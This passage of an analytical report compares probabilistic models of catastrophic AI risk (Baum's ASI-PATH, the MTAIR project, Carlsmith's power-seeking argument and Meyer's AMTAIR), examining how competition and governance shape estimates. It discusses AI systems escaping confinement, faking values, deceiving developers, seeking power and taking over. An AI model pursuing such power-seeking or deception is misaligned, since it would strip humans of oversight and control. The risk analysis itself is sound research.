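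With the numbers in the table, the rule favours different policies for Bostrom and Goertzel. On Bostrom's view, attempts at safe goals already fail with probability 0.9, so confinement can raise that probability by at most 0.1. Any measure that cuts containment failure from 0.6 to below 0.54 reduces the risk, even if it makes safe goals impossible. On Goertzel's view, attempts at safe goals fail with probability only 0.4, so confinement could raise that probability by much more. If confinement cut containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the failure of safe goals from 0.4 to 0.6, the product of the two probabilities would rise from 0.20 to 0.24.

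These results fit the two men's recommendations. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argued that an AI is less likely to go astray if it engages with human minds while it modifies itself. Bostrom favoured strong confinement. Baum and colleagues suggest that the conflict might be avoidable if developers could put a good record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement. The AI could then learn from the record without outside contact, and strong confinement might be the better choice.

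Bostrom proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Baum and colleagues discuss this only as a form of confinement, but it is also a proposal about governance, because a single project would have no competitors. If it worked, it could make it harder for the AI to escape and also give developers more time for safety work. Treating the proposal only as confinement leaves out this extra time and the difficulty of getting governments to agree.

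### Where governance and competition could enter

The two men also disagree about governance. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review article on Bostrom's book, describes Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps restricting it to a small set of government-approved researchers. Governance was not among the three disagreements "of direct relevance to ASI risk" that Baum and colleagues selected.

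Of the six conditions, only the physical possibility of a takeoff is clearly something policy cannot change. Governance and competition would most obviously affect whether someone creates a seed AI, since regulators could prevent it and rivalry could encourage it. But the model fixes the probability of this at 1, so the published results would not reflect a treaty that halved it.

Competition could also increase the number of projects. Baum and colleagues leave the analysis of multiple ASI launches to future research, but the effect could be large. If three projects each had an independent 0.25 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 0.58.

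Baum and colleagues acknowledge that containing an AI and giving it safe goals both depend on how hard developers try. For example, an AI that is bad at deception could still succeed if nobody is trying hard to notice. Baum and colleagues hold this effort fixed to isolate the dispute about AI, which is reasonable for their purpose, but a regulator would try to increase it and a race might reduce it.

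Goertzel's optimism is also conditional. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that an AI would find it easier to adopt human values than to fake them, provided that people teach it with reasonable consistency and thoroughness and that it has little computing power beyond what its tasks require. Developers in a hurry might neglect the teaching, and competing developers might supply as much computing power as they could afford. The low probabilities assigned to Goertzel may therefore assume fairly favourable development conditions.

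The remaining two conditions offer less scope for governance. Rules about AI design might have an indirect effect, because design could influence whether an AI improves its own goals. Human institutions could in principle deter an AI, but Baum and colleagues think deterrence of any kind is unlikely and leave the probability of no deterrence at 1.

The grant that funded this work had broader aims. Its project summary, reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, promised models that would include both safety measures and government action, such as requiring researchers to build those measures in. The 2017 paper mentions government action only as a response to its results, saying that even a 0.1 chance of catastrophe could warrant extensive regulation. If governments did respond with such regulation, the estimate would no longer apply.

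### Letting competition move two conditions

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, and Baum and colleagues do not attempt anything like it. Suppose that competition between developers is intense with probability 0.5 and mild otherwise, and that it affects both containment and human attempts to give the AI safe goals. The overall probabilities of failure stay at their published values, 0.51 for containment and 0.55 for human attempts at safe goals. Competition changes each probability by the difference between Bostrom's and Goertzel's estimates, which is 0.1 for containment and 0.5 for safe goals. The probability that the AI fails to make its own goals safe stays at 0.905.

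| | Containment fails | Human attempts at safe goals fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.405 |
| Mild competition | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Average of the two | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.265 |
| Published calculation | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.254 |

The overall risk rises from 0.254 to 0.265. The error is smaller than in the example of the two safeguards because competition changes the probability of containment failure by only 0.1 here. But that 0.1 came from a dispute about detecting bad values, and competition could affect every part of containment, including whether developers attempt it. If competition changed the probability of containment failure by 0.5 as well, from 0.26 to 0.76, the overall risk would be 0.31.

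The larger effect is on the risk in each state of the world. Even in the table, catastrophe is more than three times as likely under intense competition as under mild competition. With the wider range for containment, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.07 respectively, a bigger gap than the one between Bostrom and Goertzel. These effect sizes are assumptions, so they show only that competition could matter more than the philosophical dispute. The published range of 0.10 to 0.51 covers only disagreement about AI, with developers' behaviour held constant.

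### Why the model is so small

Baum and colleagues kept the model small mainly for convenience. They set three conditions to 1 because these were irrelevant to the dispute as they had framed it, and assumed that either Bostrom or Goertzel was right about each point to make the analysis easier to carry out and explain. They warn that too much detail can burden experts and analysts. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum likewise favour a single model of the most important policy-relevant factors "at a tractable level of detail", and reject the idea of one model that answers every question.

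Baum and colleagues considered risk models of ASI so simple at this stage that adding detail would improve them. According to Kumar, they had already expanded the core model in a document of about 100 pages, which they hoped to publish as a book. For future work, they recommended formal surveys of experts, a wider range of views, tests of how sensitive the results are to each number, and estimates for the three conditions they had set to 1. They did not mention testing whether the six conditions depend on one another.

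## The MTAIR project: a race module and governing systems

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built a much larger model than ASI-PATH and included both background conditions in the diagram itself. Competition between developers is an input called "Race to HLMI", and "governing systems" can stop a leading developer from taking over the world. Neither is a decision node, so a user has to estimate how likely a race or effective governance is.

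The team defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. This is a lower threshold than the superintelligence in ASI-PATH. The model also starts earlier than ASI-PATH does, with the price of computing and progress in neuroscience.

### From a map of disagreements to a model

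The project grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was then a PhD student, described it as a map of key and controversial hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (*Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”*, 2019). Cottier and Shah hoped the diagram would help researchers identify where they disagreed. They left out some important premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, including that people will use AI in settings where its failures could be catastrophic.

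This rule suits a map of disagreements better than a model of risk. If every researcher expected developers to race, the rule would exclude the race from the map, even though it could be the largest influence on the outcome.

David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led the MTAIR project, which began with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Manheim, writing under the username Davidmanheim (2021), said in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* that the project aimed to map how the main hypotheses and disputes relate and to turn that map into software that can hold probabilities.

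### Modules, aliases and arrows

The team built the model in Analytica, Lumina's modelling program. In the model's diagrams, an oval usually stands for an uncertain variable, such as the future price of computing. A box with a bold outline is a module, which contains its own diagram. Small squares marked AND, OR or NOT combine variables as gates do in a fault tree, though the software also allows other formulas.

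A variable that matters in several modules is defined in one and appears in the others as an alias, a copy that links back to the original. This avoids the problem that repeated events cause in fault trees. If a "race" node had aliases in five modules, Analytica would use the same value for it in all five, and any failures it made more likely would be correlated in the results.

The arrows in MTAIR's model never form a loop, so it handles feedback badly, as the team acknowledges. The team gives the example that AI systems short of HLMI might raise economic output, which would pay for more AI. Racing is also a feedback process, because one company speeds up in response to another. A modeller can represent feedback without a loop by giving each year its own node, so that racing in one year affects AI progress in the next. MTAIR instead has a single race module among its inputs.

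MTAIR's arrows follow Analytica's convention and need not be causal. One arrow in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post by Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth on what happens around and after HLMI, runs from effect to cause. The number of breakthroughs still needed helps determine when HLMI arrives, but Martin and Eth draw the arrow from the arrival date to the number of breakthroughs because an early arrival would suggest that few were needed. They acknowledge that readers may find this backwards.

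Such an arrow is harmless if everything else that affects the date of HLMI also has whatever arrow it needs to the number of breakthroughs. Otherwise, it can falsely connect those other factors to breakthroughs. A race also brings HLMI forward by increasing spending, but Martin and Eth do not list it among the things that bear on the number of breakthroughs.

Suppose that few breakthroughs are needed with probability 0.5, that developers race with probability 0.5, and that the two are independent. The chance of an early HLMI is as follows:

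| | Race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Few breakthroughs needed | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Many breakthroughs needed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Learning that developers are racing should leave the probability of "few breakthroughs" at 0.5. With the arrows as Martin and Eth describe them, the probability rises to 0.575, because a race makes an early date more likely and an early date suggests few breakthroughs. In their model, needing few breakthroughs makes a sudden jump in ability more likely, and a sudden jump tends to leave one project far ahead. A race would therefore seem to make a takeover slightly more likely for a reason that has nothing to do with racing. Using the model to evaluate a law against racing would overstate the law's benefit by the same amount.

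### What a race changes

None of the eight posts that Davidmanheim lists is about the race module or governance. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, goes through the main parts of the model but mentions neither. The team told one reader that the model was available privately. In public, the team has explained the race module mostly in posts about other modules, which describe what a race affects but not what makes one likely.

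| Variable | Effect of a race | What follows in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of an HLMI project | Rises to match technology firms' research budgets as a share of world GDP, or to about 1% of the richest country's GDP if governments race and one starts a state project | HLMI arrives earlier |
| Progress in algorithms | Speeds up, because developers invest more | HLMI arrives earlier |
| Secrecy about innovations | Increases | Fewer projects have comparable systems |
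| Leaders eliminating or absorbing weaker projects | Becomes more likely | Fewer projects have comparable systems |

The 1% figure comes from the Apollo and Manhattan projects. Without a race or a state project, the budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021, may follow the recent trend in spending on computation for some years, and then grows roughly with the world economy.

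How much a race matters to the arrival date depends on how the team combines its forecasts. It makes one forecast by working through particular ways of building HLMI, which is where bigger budgets and better algorithms have most of their effect. It makes others by comparing HLMI with past technologies or extending trends in automation, and then takes a weighted average. If the detailed forecast had half the weight, and a race brought its average date forward by ten years without changing the others, the combined average would move by only five. (The other forecasts respond to a race only if progress in hardware turns out to be the main cause of progress in algorithms, because the team would then base them on computing power instead of time.)

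In the published account, a race makes HLMI more dangerous mainly by bringing it forward, which leaves less time for safety research. But a hurried developer may also skip tests or ignore a bad result, however long safety researchers have had to prepare, and this is much of what people usually mean when they say that competition makes AI unsafe. The team's description of its safety modules has no arrow for this effect. If HLMI arrived in the same year with or without a race, safety research would have the same chance of success in both cases, unless the user changed other estimates by hand.

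A race also affects the module "HLMI is Distributed", which concerns whether many comparably powerful systems will exist or only a few. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects concentration, whereas Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson expect HLMI to be widely distributed. In the model, intense competition before HLMI favours concentration afterwards, because secrecy makes imitation harder and leaders become more willing to buy or destroy their rivals.

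This could happen if the race has a clear leader, but if several developers are almost level, a race could produce several HLMIs within months of each other. The team does allow for easy imitation, which would help weaker projects catch up, but treats it as a separate variable. A useful race module would need to distinguish a close race from one with a clear leader, since the two could have opposite effects on concentration.

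### Governing systems as a barrier to takeover

In one of MTAIR's two main outcomes, which resembles the catastrophe in ASI-PATH, a misaligned leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over the rest of the world. A "project" includes both the AI and the people directing it, and could be a company team, a state laboratory, an army or a coalition. It can be misaligned because the AI has bad goals or because the AI faithfully serves people with bad goals. MTAIR therefore covers who controls the technology more fully than ASI-PATH, which concentrates on the AI's goals.

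In the MTAIR model, the leading project can gain the advantage only if governing systems, which include governments, institutions, laws and norms, fail to stop it. Barrett and Baum did not model action by the rest of society as an intervention, a gap that this condition partly fills.

However, the team also counts AI systems, including rival HLMI projects, as governing systems. This is reasonable, since a rival with similar technology might be better able to stop a takeover than a court, but it makes competition a form of governance. Anyone estimating a single probability that governing systems will work has to combine the strength of the law with the strength of the leader's rivals, and these may move in opposite directions. For example, a state that merged all its AI companies into one project would extend its own control but remove the rivals.

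It would also be easy to count the rivals twice by treating them as governing systems. The model has three routes to a DSA: several HLMIs form a coalition, the first HLMI wins before competitors appear, or one HLMI pulls ahead of the others. All three depend on whether HLMI is distributed, so rivals already affect the chance of a takeover through that module.

The team is very uncertain about how large an advantage a project would need to take over. It sets an upper limit by assuming that a project producing more than half of world GDP would in effect have taken over without using force. A project that was good at manipulating people might need much less. The team points out that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe, not beforehand.

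To estimate the chance of this purely economic takeover, the team compares the leader's head start with the time it would need to outgrow everyone else. If the leader begins with 0.1% of world output and the rest of the economy stands still, it passes half of world output after about ten doublings. A one-year head start is enough if the leader's output doubles every month, but it needs a decade if its output doubles every year.

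Competition should matter a great deal here, because close rivals leave the leader with a short head start. But the team proposes to estimate the head start from typical leads in large engineering projects and from how much of its lead the leader would keep during takeoff, and does not mention the race module. A user who learned that three companies were almost level could therefore raise the probability of a race without changing the head start in the calculation.

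### Catastrophe without a winner

MTAIR's other main outcome, "Loss of Control", has no equivalent in ASI-PATH. Nobody gains a DSA. Many HLMI systems spread through the economy, and humanity suffers existential harm from the system as a whole. The team describes three versions:

| | Misaligned AI needed? | Must society depend on AI? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling Catastrophe | Yes | Probably | AIs pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and the difference is large enough to be disastrous |
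| Correlated Automation Failure | Yes | Probably | AIs seek influence and collectively take power from humans |
| Extreme Moloch | No | No | Competition destroys most of what people value |

Extreme Moloch takes its name from a popular essay about destructive competition. In this scenario, AI does help people and groups get what they want, but their rivalry uses up most of the potential gains. For example, two states with perfectly obedient AIs might spend nearly all their new wealth arming against each other. Better alignment research would not prevent this. Competition plays a much more direct part here than in ASI-PATH, where a rival could only interfere with somebody else's AI.

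The other two scenarios require society to depend on AI, because otherwise people might be able to switch the systems off or rebuild after a collapse. Dependence is more likely if there is a strong incentive to take humans "out of the loop", letting AI systems act without human approval. Competition is one source of that incentive, since a company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that does not. Dependence is also more likely if HLMI greatly speeds up economic growth.

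So competition matters in the race module, among the governing systems, in the leader's head start, in the incentive to remove humans and in Extreme Moloch. The published descriptions do not give these a common parent. The race module does affect Extreme Moloch indirectly, because it affects whether HLMI is distributed, which affects whether anybody gains a DSA. But in the model, racing leads to concentration, so a race makes Extreme Moloch less likely through this path.

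The growth rate after HLMI comes closer to being a common parent, because faster growth both widens the leader's advantage and makes society more dependent on AI. The model is therefore better able to represent several things going wrong because of rapid growth than because of intense competition. A user who expected intense competition to cause these problems would have to adjust each variable separately, and the model would still treat the remaining uncertainty about those variables as unrelated.

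The team could easily fix this by adding an "intensity of competition" node and putting an alias of it in each of the five places. One variable may be too few, though, because companies might compete fiercely while governments cooperate, and rivalry before HLMI might disappear afterwards.

### Preventing a takeover leaves other routes open

All three versions of loss of control require that nobody gains a DSA. Governing systems that stop a takeover therefore close one route to catastrophe and satisfy a precondition for the others. If d is the probability that somebody gains a DSA, m the probability of catastrophe if somebody does, and l the probability of loss of control if nobody does, the total risk is

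d × m + (1 − d) × l

Reducing d by some amount reduces the total risk by that amount times (m − l). If l is larger than m, preventing takeovers makes catastrophe more likely.

Suppose that governing systems cut the chance of a DSA from 0.5 to 0.1, and that a DSA leads to catastrophe 40% of the time. The benefit depends on what happens to l:

| | d | l | Catastrophe through a DSA | Loss of control | Total |
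|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective governing systems | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Takeovers prevented, l unchanged | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.225 | 0.265 |
| Prevented by laws that also restrain competition | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| Prevented by strong rivals | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.315 | 0.355 |

If l stays the same, governing systems remove 0.16 of risk from takeovers but add 0.10 from loss of control. A policy that only stops any one project from dominating therefore does not make AI safe. The diagram is right to show this, because people who worry mainly about a takeover could easily miss the harm that a balance of power might allow. Extreme Moloch is the clearest example. If researchers solved alignment and the leading project had good intentions, m would be close to zero. Destructive competition could still occur if nobody took control, so preventing the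 takeover would increase the risk.

This uncomfortable argument for letting somebody take over the world depends on trusting the leading project, and m includes the possibility that the project's own leaders cause the catastrophe. It also depends on the structure of the diagram, because the team connects governing systems to the chance of a DSA but does not mention them in its account of loss of control. Governments strong enough to stop the most powerful AI project could presumably also limit an arms race or require human approval for important decisions. If so, l should fall when governance improves, as in the third row of the table. Without that connection, the model will tend to understate the value of good government.

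The last row shows the opposite error. Rivals can prevent a takeover but also make destructive competition worse. Because laws and rivals both count as governing systems, a user cannot tell from "governing systems succeed" whether l should go up or down. The trade-off between takeover and loss of control is a real insight, but its size, and sometimes its direction, comes from how the team grouped the variables.

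The team considers the logic of this part of the model too binary, because real outcomes would be less distinct and causes would not lead to effects so absolutely. In the diagram, an actor either has a DSA or does not. In reality, a company might dominate one continent while its rivals compete elsewhere, which could create both kinds of danger at once.

The model also leaves out worlds in which some HLMIs are aligned and others are not. Governance might matter most in these worlds, since aligned systems could help police the rest. Competition would matter there too, because careless developers might drive careful ones out of business. The model cannot represent either process with a single variable for whether "HLMI is misaligned".

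Finally, the team does not model recovery from a temporary loss of control. The model ends at points of no return, from which an existential catastrophe is very likely, although the possibility of recovery does influence one earlier condition, society's dependence on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could grow into civilizational ones, argues that the loss of realistic recovery options needs its own explanation, separate from the initial failure and the failure of protective barriers. A government's ability to respond to a disaster would belong at that stage. In MTAIR, governance can prevent a takeover, but the model has no input for how well governance copes afterwards.

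### Technical agendas in detail, governance agendas in outline

In its introduction to the model, the team promised to show how both technical and governance agendas affect the risk, but its later work on safety agendas covers only technical research. The team called this later work much less finished than the rest, but still modelled one technical agenda in some detail.

That agenda is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal to build a capable AI in stages while keeping its goals aligned with those of a human overseer. The team treats IDA as a workable solution to part of the alignment problem only if researchers finish in time, the method is competitive with other ways of building HLMI, and an AI that did perfectly on the training objective would have acceptable aims. Each condition depends on further variables. For example, the chance of finishing in time depends on investment,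 luck and whether some warning sign leads people to speed up safety research.

The team also drew simpler diagrams for foundational research on how to design reliable agents, and explained why it could not yet include transparency research, which tries to reveal how AI systems work internally. In the model, success in IDA makes it more likely that people will be able to correct an HLMI after building it. Foundational research contributes to a separate module for aligning HLMI in advance.

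The condition that IDA must be competitive rests on an unstated assumption about governance. The team requires that IDA not cost too much to train, perform well enough in use, and work at any level of ability. These requirements make sense if developers are free to choose a cheaper and more dangerous method. An expensive method might still succeed if the law required everyone to use it, or if there were only one developer. As described, the three requirements apply regardless of how much competition there is, so the model assumes the competitive pressure that its race module was supposed to estimate.

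The team could have analysed a governance agenda in the same way. For example, a treaty limiting the computing power of AI projects would succeed only if countries agreed to it before HLMI arrived, enough of them joined, and the limits prevented the dangerous systems. Success would affect the race module, the budget of the largest projects, the strength of governing systems, and whether HLMI arrives at all. The team recognizes that humanity could avoid misaligned HLMI by coordinating never to build it, but says that the model does not yet include this possibility.

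Governance also plays smaller roles elsewhere in the model. Legal and social barriers can prevent whole brain emulation, because many people find it ethically troubling, but the team describes no such barrier to HLMI based on ordinary machine learning. Governments can also fund a very large project, which would bring HLMI forward and concentrate it. The published parts of the model therefore show governments developing HLMI about as often as regulating it.

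### Why there is no probability of catastrophe

The team intended to turn the map into a quantitative model after finishing the qualitative version. Experts would provide probabilities, or users would enter their own, and the software would run the model many times with values drawn at random from those estimates to produce a probability for each kind of catastrophe. The team had built a dashboard for entering numbers, but told a reader during the series that it had not done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation.

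The MTAIR team had good reasons not to simply send out a survey. If people understand HLMI differently or reject the concept, asking when it will arrive is unhelpful, and averaging their answers would combine replies to different questions. The team wanted to understand how experts thought before asking them for numbers, so it adapted pile sorting, an exercise from anthropology and sociology. Participants sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. They can duplicate a card that belongs in two groups or add one that is missing.

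The team tested the pile-sorting exercise on its own members but had not yet used it with outside experts when it published its post on elicitation. It was also unsure how to summarize the results except in long qualitative discussions. The exercise might have revealed that one expert groups "race" with company strategy and another with international relations, which would have been useful to know before asking either for a probability.

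Choosing experts was also difficult. The team suggested AI safety researchers for disputes about definitions, and machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists for other questions. It also considered forecasters without specialist knowledge, who may give more accurate probabilities. Its examples did not include people who study regulation, international relations or competition between firms, though governing systems and the race module would require their expertise.

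Even if experts had answered every question, there would still have been doubts about the model's structure. The team planned to include "meta-uncertainties" as reasons for less confidence in the results, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the diagram itself is wrong. This would widen the range of answers, but users could not tell from it that a particular arrow was missing, such as one from governing systems to Extreme Moloch.

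The posts do contain a few illustrative probabilities for the arrival of HLMI. One calculation is based on three other ambitious scientific projects. Nuclear energy and the internet succeeded and a cure for cancer has not, which makes two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year. After allowing for 66 years of unsuccessful AI research, the team gets a chance of about 0.9% that HLMI would arrive in 2022. The team calls the example dubious and uses it only to explain the method. Competition and governance affect the result only through whatever influence they had on those three projects.

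The 2022 summary report describes software that can incorporate probabilities, and its stated purposes are exploration, planning and decision support. The project never published a probability of catastrophe from its full model. The team demonstrated the software with Carlsmith's six-premise argument, which was simpler and already had numbers. They used this argument as the "inside view", meaning the estimate that comes from reasoning about AI in detail, and combined it with an "outside view" from more general considerations. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a diagram from the demonstration. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a successor project that set out to automate the construction of such models.

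## Carlsmith's six premises, and the same argument as a Bayesian network

Carlsmith's argument, which the MTAIR team used to demonstrate its software, has six premises, each with a probability. If all six are true, a catastrophe follows. Governance and competition appear only in his reasons for some of the probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much his total depends on either, even if the total is correct.

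### The premises and their probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all humans by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The worry is that more power would help such a system achieve almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it.

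| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Competition and institutions in Carlsmith's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | None given |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | None given: the main reason is that planning and strategic awareness are useful |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in practice than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Regulation and liability discourage risky deployment, while competition encourages it |
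| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Weak international coordination and pressure to keep up make this more likely, while regulation makes it less likely |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | The world might "get its act together" after the earlier damage |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None given |

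Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, applies only if AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit every premise.

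In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives only the new total, so we can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely. Raising premises 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each, to 50%, 81% and 50%, would bring the total to 10%. Someone might raise them this way after concluding that alignment is harder than they had thought, or that governments are less competent.

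Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as very rough. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing the values at random from distributions gave a somewhat narrower range, but he warns that this method misses some correlations. Bad governance could easily create such a correlation. If institutions are worse than Carlsmith expected, his figures for premises 3, 4 and 5 are probably all too low, but independent draws will seldom make all three high at once.

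### Competition and institutions as reasons for a number

Premise 2 could hold without competition, because a monopolist could also have strong incentives to build a useful system. The 20% chance that the premise is false mainly reflects the possibility that people can do most tasks with collections of specialised systems that do not plan.

Competition matters more in Carlsmith's discussion of deployment. Time spent on safety is time not spent on making a system more capable. A developer with a secure lead might accept the delay, but one that could lose its position might take more risk, and its rivals might then do the same. The number of developers also matters, because even if most are careful, one may be overconfident or care less about the harm to others. If the least careful developers also progress fastest, they could end up with the most powerful systems. (Carlsmith notes that responsible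 developers may have more money and talent, which would work against this.)

Carlsmith does not assume that competition always ruins safety. Drug companies benefit from being first to market, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. He also makes a pessimistic comparison to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote.

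Carlsmith also expects institutions to change as AI systems fail. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or an international agreement, much as nuclear accidents contributed to countries using less nuclear power. Premise 5 therefore depends on the institutions of a world that has already suffered a disaster and may have responded to it. A chain of premises represents this change quite naturally because each premise refers to a particular stage. A network with a single, fixed governance node would need a second node for the response.

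### How the chain absorbs a background condition

In the earlier example of two safeguards, the chance that both fail is 0.13. This is the 0.3 chance that testing fails multiplied by 0.433, the chance that outside review fails if testing has failed, rather than by outside review's overall 0.3 chance of failing. The calculation gives the correct answer even though it doesn't include governance.

The same is true of Carlsmith's premises. If C is a background condition, such as the intensity of competition, then the probability of any premise is an average over the possible values of C:

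P(premise given earlier premises) = sum over c of P(C = c given earlier premises) × P(premise given earlier premises and C = c)

Each premise that turns out to be true is evidence about C, so the weights in this average change from one premise to the next. Carlsmith's six numbers can therefore fully account for competition, if he updated his view of it at every step.

For example, suppose competition is equally likely to be intense or mild, and affects only premises 3, 4 and 5. The effects below are invented, but they reproduce Carlsmith's figures exactly.

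| | Intense competition | Mild competition | Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Premise 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Premise 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All six premises | 9.1% | 1.2% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's probability of 0.65 for premise 4 is above the midpoint of 0.80 and 0.40 because premise 3 is more likely to be true under intense competition. Learning that premise 3 is true raises the probability of intense competition from 0.5 to 0.625, and learning that premise 4 is also true raises it to 0.77.

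Carlsmith warns that it can be hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, and that people may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Someone who kept the probability of intense competition at 0.5 throughout, instead of updating it, would give premise 4 a probability of 0.60 and premise 5 a probability of 0.33. The total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%.

### What less competition would change

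Now suppose a treaty makes competition mild. In this example the risk falls from 5.1% to 1.2%, but that change can't be calculated from Carlsmith's six numbers alone. The same six numbers would also be correct if competition had no effect, and the risk would then stay at 5.1%.

Revising only the premise that the treaty most obviously affects is not enough either. An analyst might decide that mild competition mainly prevents reckless deployment, and so lower premise 4 from 0.65 to 0.40. The resulting risk of 3.2% is more than twice the correct figure because premises 3 and 5 still reflect a good chance of intense competition. To find the treaty's effect, the analyst has to re-estimate every premise for a world with mild competition. That includes the first two, since slower development might mean that nobody can build APS systems by 2070.

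Carlsmith does something similar for incentives in an appendix, where he restates the argument with three premises and leaves out the one about strong incentives. His probability for the premise about the difficulty of alignment then falls from 40% to 35%, because he thinks that without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. If incentives are strong 80% of the time, these figures imply that the alignment premise has a probability of (0.35 − 0.80 × 0.40) / 0.20, or 15%, when incentives are weak. This estimate is rough, since changing the 35% by one percentage point would move it by five. It still suggests that Carlsmith thought weak incentives would make the premise much less likely, though this can't be seen from the original six numbers.

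Carlsmith says he is not discussing which interventions might reduce the risk. He wanted to estimate the risk and help people disagree about it productively, and for that purpose it is reasonable to leave competition implicit in the probabilities. This also avoids having to define "intense competition" or say how likely it is, but it makes his argument harder for other people to use to evaluate policies.

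### Turning the argument into a network

Valentin Meyer wanted to make arguments like Carlsmith's usable for that purpose. His master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system called AMTAIR, which uses a language model to convert a written argument into a Bayesian network. Meyer says that it reduces weeks of manual work to minutes. It has five steps:

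1. The language model reads the text and lists its variables, their possible values and what influences what. It writes these in ArgDown, a notation in which causes are indented beneath their effects.
2. Ordinary software reads this outline and generates a question for each probability that the network might need.
3. The language model answers the questions, which produces a version of the outline with probabilities, called BayesDown.
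4. The software builds the network and its probability tables.
5. The user explores the result in an interactive diagram.

Separating the structure from the probabilities lets a person check the arrows before anyone assigns numbers. Meyer tested the system on the rain and sprinkler example, using three sentences that contained no probabilities. One says that "we usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains. The system turned this into a 1% chance of the sprinkler running, but a reader could equally have chosen 10% or 20%.

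Meyer then applied AMTAIR to Carlsmith's report. The resulting network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and its longest causal chains are six levels deep. Misaligned power-seeking has several causes and several effects. Technical problems influence how difficult alignment is, and corrective mechanisms can interrupt the path to catastrophe. The network is closer to Carlsmith's full discussion than his list of premises is, because it includes some of the reasons behind the numbers.

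Incentives are the background condition whose effect is easiest to follow. They are a parent of "deployment decisions", along with deception by the AI. The table gives the probability that developers deploy a potentially misaligned system:

| | AI deceives people | AI does not deceive people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Weak incentives | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With this table, a user can estimate how a policy would affect deployment without revising the whole argument. If a policy changed incentives from strong to weak, the probability of deployment would fall from 0.75 to 0.30 without deception, and from 0.90 to 0.60 with it. The software could then recalculate the probability of catastrophe, which a user cannot do this way when the argument is only a product of six numbers.

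It is less clear which real policy this would represent. Carlsmith's incentives are weak mainly when planning systems turn out not to be very useful, which no regulator can bring about. A regulator could fine reckless developers or reduce the pressure from rivals, but the deployment node's only parents are incentives and deception, so the user would have to represent either measure as a change in one of those. Meyer says that understanding the arrow from incentives to deployment requires knowing how organisations behave under competitive pressure. So, as in Carlsmith's chain, at least some of the effect of competition is part of the reasoning behind a probability.

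The network treats deployment as a single decision, so it also leaves out the number of developers, which Carlsmith considered important. If twenty developers each independently had a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. A treaty that halved the number of developers would reduce this to 40%, but a user would have to calculate that effect outside the network and enter it by hand.

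Like MTAIR's model, the network cannot contain feedback loops, although Carlsmith describes competition as a feedback loop. Meyer instructs the language model to capture feedback where it finds it, but also to produce a diagram without loops, so the diagram can show only one direction of influence or must leave the process out.

### Whose arrows and whose numbers

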